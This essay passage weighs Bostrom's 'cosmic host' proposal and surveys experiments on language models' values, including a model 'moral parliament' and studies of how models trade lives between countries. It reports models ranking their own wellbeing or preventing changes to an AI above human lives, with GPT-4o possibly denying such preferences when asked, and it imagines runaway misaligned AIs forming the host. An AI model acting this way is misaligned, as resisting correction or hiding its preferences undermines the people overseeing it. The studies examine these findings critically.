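These are grounds for believing in very different kinds of host. Someone running our world as a simulation could step in at any time, but a civilization far beyond the observable universe can't reach us at all. Bostrom thinks it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains any other civilizations. So a sceptic can agree that a host probably exists and still doubt that we will ever hear from it.

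Bostrom thinks such a host could care about us anyway. He compares the host to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. Even if they could legally inject a serum that made the child want to, they might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy, while still hoping the child would choose the farm.

### Why a newcomer might defer

Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons to respect the host's norms. The prudential reason is that the host may treat us according to how we behave. He suggests several possible moral reasons. Morality might partly consist of such norms, or of an idealized version of them. We might also owe the host ordinary courtesy. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger has some reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to shut it. And if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, Bostrom sees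 no reason to think our species is better at finding them than the average member of the host, which knows more than we do about almost everything else.

Bostrom concludes that humans should approach the host with humility and build superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen". Such an AI would cooperate widely and respect the host's preferences. It might keep some of its resources for its own purposes and have some influence over the norms. He lists several ways to divide that influence, including one vote per person, per country, per civilization or per joule of free energy, and "more powerful civilizations have more votes". He thinks we shouldn't insist on the rule that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order uses another.

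The courtesy argument works only for small demands. Bostrom's other example is an immigrant who obeys laws she considers mildly harmful, but few people think she must also obey a law that orders her death. Bostrom doesn't say what the norms require, so he can't rule out that the host agrees with Williams's fair-minded visitors that this part of the universe would be better without us.

A different weakness of the argument from knowledge is that it treats skill in other subjects as evidence of skill in morality. A paperclip maximizer could surpass us in physics, engineering and psychology, and we would still have no reason to ask it for moral advice. Bostrom might reply that the average member of the host is more trustworthy than one maximizer, but whether that is true depends on how the members came to have their values, which nobody knows.

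### Five assumptions, each resting on the last

A critic who analyzed the proposal in 2026 arranged its assumptions as a ladder, in which each one needs those before it:

1. Some version of rationality is a useful guide to how aliens and superintelligent AIs think.
2. At least some advanced civilizations can coordinate on a large scale, perhaps without any contact.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
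4. Some of these preferences bind us morally or give us prudent reasons to comply.
5. A superintelligence could find out what they are.

The first assumption is questionable because many organisms do very well with simple rules of thumb suited to their surroundings. Octopuses have dexterous arms but no technology, which may reflect a lack of need more than a lack of intelligence. The critic also distinguishes being effective from being morally reasonable, because an alien could be very well adapted to its world and have no concept of a moral reason.

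The third assumption excludes any civilization that would rather be left alone. The critic surveys several such civilizations that writers and astronomers have proposed. Some merge with their environment and stop expanding, as the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined. Others hide because they fear attack, and others hibernate for billions of years until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. If most advanced civilizations are like this, the host is a minority that happens to want to govern. The hibernating civilizations might also wake up and reject whatever the host agreed on in the meantime.

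The fifth assumption matters most in practice, since nobody can defer to norms without knowing what they are. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working them out, and suggests preserving resources and keeping options open until then. But the critic points out that finding out whether a host exists at all may require astronomical observation, not just reasoning or simulation.

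### Norms without a meeting

The critic describes three ways in which norms could form between civilizations: contact, influence and correlated reasoning.

Civilizations that meet could develop rules as people do, through repeated dealings in which each side watches the other. But light takes years to travel between stars, so most dealings would be close to one-offs, and each side could check only what happened near their shared border. A rule about how a civilization treats its own inhabitants would therefore be very hard to enforce.

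A strong civilization might instead influence places that it doesn't govern, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did, because influence tends to take less effort than direct rule. The critic usefully distinguishes a norm, which lasts because several parties expect one another to keep it, from domination, where a rule holds only because one party can impose it with almost no effort. People might still have prudent reasons to obey such a rule, but their moral reasons would be weaker.

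Civilizations that can never meet might still cooperate if they reason alike. Suppose two civilizations each have 100 units of resources to spend on their own projects. Each could instead spend 10 units on something the other would value at 30. If both do this, each ends up with 120. If neither does, each has 100. If only one does, it has 90 and the other has 130, so each is better off keeping its resources whatever the other does.

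Let *p* be the probability that the other civilization makes the same choice. A civilization that gives can expect 120*p* + 90(1 − *p*), and one that keeps its resources can expect 100*p* + 130(1 − *p*). Giving has the higher expected value when *p* is above two-thirds. Each civilization treats its own decision as evidence about what a similar mind will decide, without exchanging messages or promises. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, since the choice doesn't cause anything to happen on the other side.

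This is the most speculative of the three ways, but it is the only one that could connect us with civilizations beyond the observable universe. It also favours similar minds. Two civilizations that think alike can expect to match, while a third that thinks differently gets nothing from either, however much it could have offered.

### Who gets a vote

Kant thought that the moral law binds every rational being, whether or not anyone has agreed to it or can enforce it. Bostrom's norms come from what powerful beings actually want or agree to, so they depend much more on who those beings are, as his list of voting rules shows.

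Imagine three civilizations deciding whether to ban everyone from making simulated people suffer. The Reds have 10 billion people and 5% of the energy, and the Blues have 20 billion people and 15%. Both support the ban. The Greens, who have 50 billion people and 80% of the energy, oppose it because they run simulations in which a trillion people suffer.

| Voting rule | For the ban | Against | Result |
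|---|---|---|---|
| One civilization, one vote | 2 | 1 | Passes |
| One person, one vote | 30 billion | 50 billion | Fails |
| Votes in proportion to energy | 20% | 80% | Fails |
| One person, one vote, simulated people included | 1,030 billion | 50 billion | Passes |

The civilizations can't choose among these rules by voting until they have decided whose votes count. If they bargain without any rule, the Greens have the most to offer or threaten with, while the simulated people have nothing to offer or threaten with. Leake made the same objection to a bargain among all agents, because it could leave out cows.

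Bostrom's argument allows for a benevolent host that protects the simulated people for their own sake. But that protection would come from values the host's members already had, and a host with other values would not provide it.

Another reply relies on uncertainty, which Bostrom compares to Rawls's veil of ignorance. The Greens can't be sure that they aren't in a simulation themselves. If they think that simulators everywhere tend to reason alike, they have a selfish reason to treat simulated people well, because their own simulators may follow the same policy. This is a good argument, but it protects only those whom the Greens might turn out to be. The Greens know that they aren't cattle, so it doesn't protect cattle.

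The critic proposes a minimal set of norms that very different civilizations might share: keep accurate beliefs, give some weight to all moral patients, prioritize preventing extreme suffering, cooperate with peers and avoid irreversible steps. These norms cover the cattle, but the critic expects them only from reflective, cooperative agents who care about what happens across the universe. Accuracy, caution and cooperation among peers would serve almost any such agent. Concern for beings who can't return it would not, so expecting the host to be kind to cattle assumes that its members are already kind.

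In an appendix, Bostrom considers the uncomfortable possibility that most civilizations fail to align their AIs, and that these failures nearly always produce the same goal. The host would then consist mainly of runaway AIs with that goal, and it might prefer that we fail too. Its members could live in perfect harmony and accept the same norm in every galaxy, yet have no interest in anybody's welfare. Everyone able to agree would accept that norm, but it would still reflect one very particular standpoint.

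### A parliament of six delegates

Nobody can ask the host what it wants, but researchers can ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, whether they would defer to such a host. The same critic tried this in 2026. The critic began by writing "constitutions", documents of principles that guide how a model should behave. The starting text had 37 clauses and was based on principles published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

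Six delegates, all played by language models, then proposed changes to each clause. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's web page, lists them as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a member of Japan's Kyoto School of philosophy, and a delegate for the cosmic host. Another model combined their proposals into one document. The experimenter varied the host delegate's voting weight from 0% to 90%, and the main comparisons used constitutions written at 10% and 90%. In the fuller write-up, these percentages represent how confident the final text should be that a host exists.

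Language models also wrote 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In each, a model had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's presumed norms. The experimenter compared each model's answers with and without a constitution in the prompt, and usually ran each dilemma three times. The models included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, and three families of models that anyone can download.

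Without a constitution, few models chose the host. Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare in 53% of cases, less suffering in 40% and the host in 7%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose less suffering. Gemini 3 Pro chose the host most often among the closed models, at 18%, but ranked it last in 66% of cases.

The 90% constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure to 35%, and the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 points. The same 90% constitution changed answers in three different ways across the Claude models.

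| Change in percentage points | Human welfare | Less suffering | The host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Thirty dilemmas with three runs each make 90 answers, so Opus 4.6's change of three points amounts to about three answers. Gemini 3 Pro's change of about 15 answers is harder to attribute to chance, though the sample is still small.

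A further test suggests that the talk of aliens didn't cause Gemini's shift. The experimenter wrote a constitution that left out the cosmos and kept only general advice about choosing policies, such as acting on rules that similar agents could all adopt. It drew partly on Kant and Rawls. Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 25 points more often under this text, compared with 17 under the cosmic one. But the new text also dropped the rule that preventing severe suffering comes first, which may explain part of the difference. In one dilemma, a machine useful for cosmic coordination ran on trillions of suffering simulated agents. Without a constitution, several models kept it running, but under the 90% text they switched it off and cited that rule.

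### How human the models stayed

The experimenter also had models discuss Bostrom's paper at length, and concluded that they remained anthropocentric while using cosmic language. In one conversation, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 took opposing roles, and the one assigned to be slightly more sympathetic to the host had more or less given up by the 24th turn. Gemini was more inventive, but it too defended its boldest proposals by saying they would help our civilization survive.

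Opus 4.1 did make one good objection to Bostrom, that deferring to powerful aliens and deferring to whoever simulates us are different problems. Fear might justify deferring to the aliens. But learning that we are simulated would change what we think the world is, and people would have to rethink their own values before they could sensibly obey someone else's.

"Anthropocentrism" fits some of these results better than others. GPT's preference for reducing suffering would extend to any creature that can suffer, including the simulated agents in the machine, so it is closer to Sidgwick's view than to partiality toward humans. The models' reluctance to choose the host may also be reasonable, because that choice often meant giving up known human welfare for norms whose content nobody knows. A thoughtful person might refuse for that reason without thinking that humans are special.

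The experimenter lists several other reasons for caution. A constitution in a prompt may not override what a model learned in training, so a model trained on the same text might behave differently. It is hard to tell whether a model reasons about the host or only recognizes the style of science fiction. Language models produced the dilemmas, the constitutions and some of the analysis, which makes the design somewhat circular. In one discussion, Gemini 3 Pro also misread the 10% constitution in its instructions as expressing 90% confidence, and when the other models quoted the text back, it called their quotations hallucinations.

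Five of the six delegates spoke for human schools of philosophy, and the sixth spoke for a host that a human philosopher had described. The experimenter then had to decide how much the sixth vote counted. Bostrom says we shouldn't make that choice for ourselves, but somebody had to make it before the parliament could produce a result.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In the dilemmas, models were asked which principle to follow. Other research infers from many small choices how much weight a model gives different outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and made them say which they preferred.

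They then looked for a set of numbers that would reproduce the choices. Each event *x* gets an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P* = Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the gap between two events equals one standard deviation, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. These numbers fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller ones'. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and also C to A in fewer than 1% of the threesomes that the researchers checked.

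To compare how lives in different countries are valued, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved in each country and fitted a utility curve, *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number saved. If two countries share the same *a*, the exchange rate between them depends only on the difference in *b*. With *a* = 1, if one country's *b* is higher by 2.3, saving one person there has the same utility as saving about ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

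That is roughly what Mazeika and colleagues found for Japan and the United States. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. Arctotherium reports in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* that the largest gap in the same research put Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan and several European countries fell in between. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

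The weights GPT-4o gives to people in different countries are an odd kind of cosmopolitanism. They cover every country in the test and don't favour the one where its makers work, but they are far from equal, whereas a cosmopolitan like Pogge gives each person equal weight. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen these weights.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' values become more alike as the models become more capable. This resembles the convergence that Bostrom hopes for among advanced civilizations, but the researchers suspect it happens simply because developers train the models on much the same text. That shared training makes the models' agreement weak evidence about whether minds from different planets would agree.

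To change a model's values, the researchers simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles from the US census and trained a small model on its preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers call the assembly a reasonable reference point for a model's values. It might be one for a model that serves Americans, but it did not include Nigerians.

### Asking the same question differently

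The ten-to-one figure drew a lot of attention and some scepticism. One reader reran part of the experiment with the released code and suspected that the models had misunderstood the question. Mazeika and colleagues had asked which of two states of the world the model preferred, such as 500 people in one group surviving an illness or 600 people in another group surviving it. A model could read this as asking which news was more welcome, without assuming that the other group dies. So the reader reworded each option to state who would be saved and who would die.

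| GPT-4o's exchange rates in the rerun | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Together, the first two rows show a Nigerian life valued at about twelve American lives under the original wording and about two under the clearer one. The countries stayed in the same order, but most of the gap disappeared.

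The reader also doubted the finding about selfishness. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of the model, valued extra healthy years much more for "you" than for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", so it may have taken "you" alone to mean a person.

Mazeika replied that his team had meant to ask about news, compared with an assumed baseline, and agreed that they should have been clearer. He said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one, and that a model doesn't have a single utility function, though he still thought its preferences were meaningful. The reader answered that the published paper had described the results as the value of lives in different countries, which most people would take to mean something else. The reader seems right, because someone may be more surprised to hear of a rescue in a poor country,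 and so welcome the news more, while thinking that everyone's life is worth the same.

### Newer models and the bare question

Arctotherium later ran a similar test on newer models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Utility Engineering* researchers work, now has models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 choose between people, companies and countries. But its *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks countries by how strongly a model's answers favor trusting them and welcoming their influence, so it doesn't update the figures about lives. It also excludes refusals, so a model that declined to rank countries at all wouldn't appear in the rankings, even though it might be the most neutral.

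The most thorough follow-up, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model's values stay the same when its task changes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all.

The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, and saving lives stayed above receiving money, but about 61% of outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least two of the tasks. For the typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate under one task was 2.47 times the rate under another, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. Human life and self-preservation, the subjects behind the most alarming claims about AI values, were among the least stable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing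 one death for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

So there is no single rate at which these models trade one life for another. This doesn't mean they have no values. A ghostwriter might argue differently in a school essay and on Reddit without changing her mind, and Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. They also tested only English prompts and five settings. But anyone who relies on a model to treat people fairly needs to know how it will behave in the setting where they use it, and a test in another setting gives limited assurance.

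Their results also count against trying to find a model's real values by removing the task and asking the bare question, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. In a separate test of 15 countries, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models which countries had better vibes, more beautiful people or a more interesting culture. With no task, all five models leaned more towards the rich countries of the Global North than they did on average. Writing a video script moved all five the other way. In the test of 50 outcomes, the bare question produced the second most unusual set of rankings, after Reddit. It also led the models to reason in a formal style, much like a school essay.
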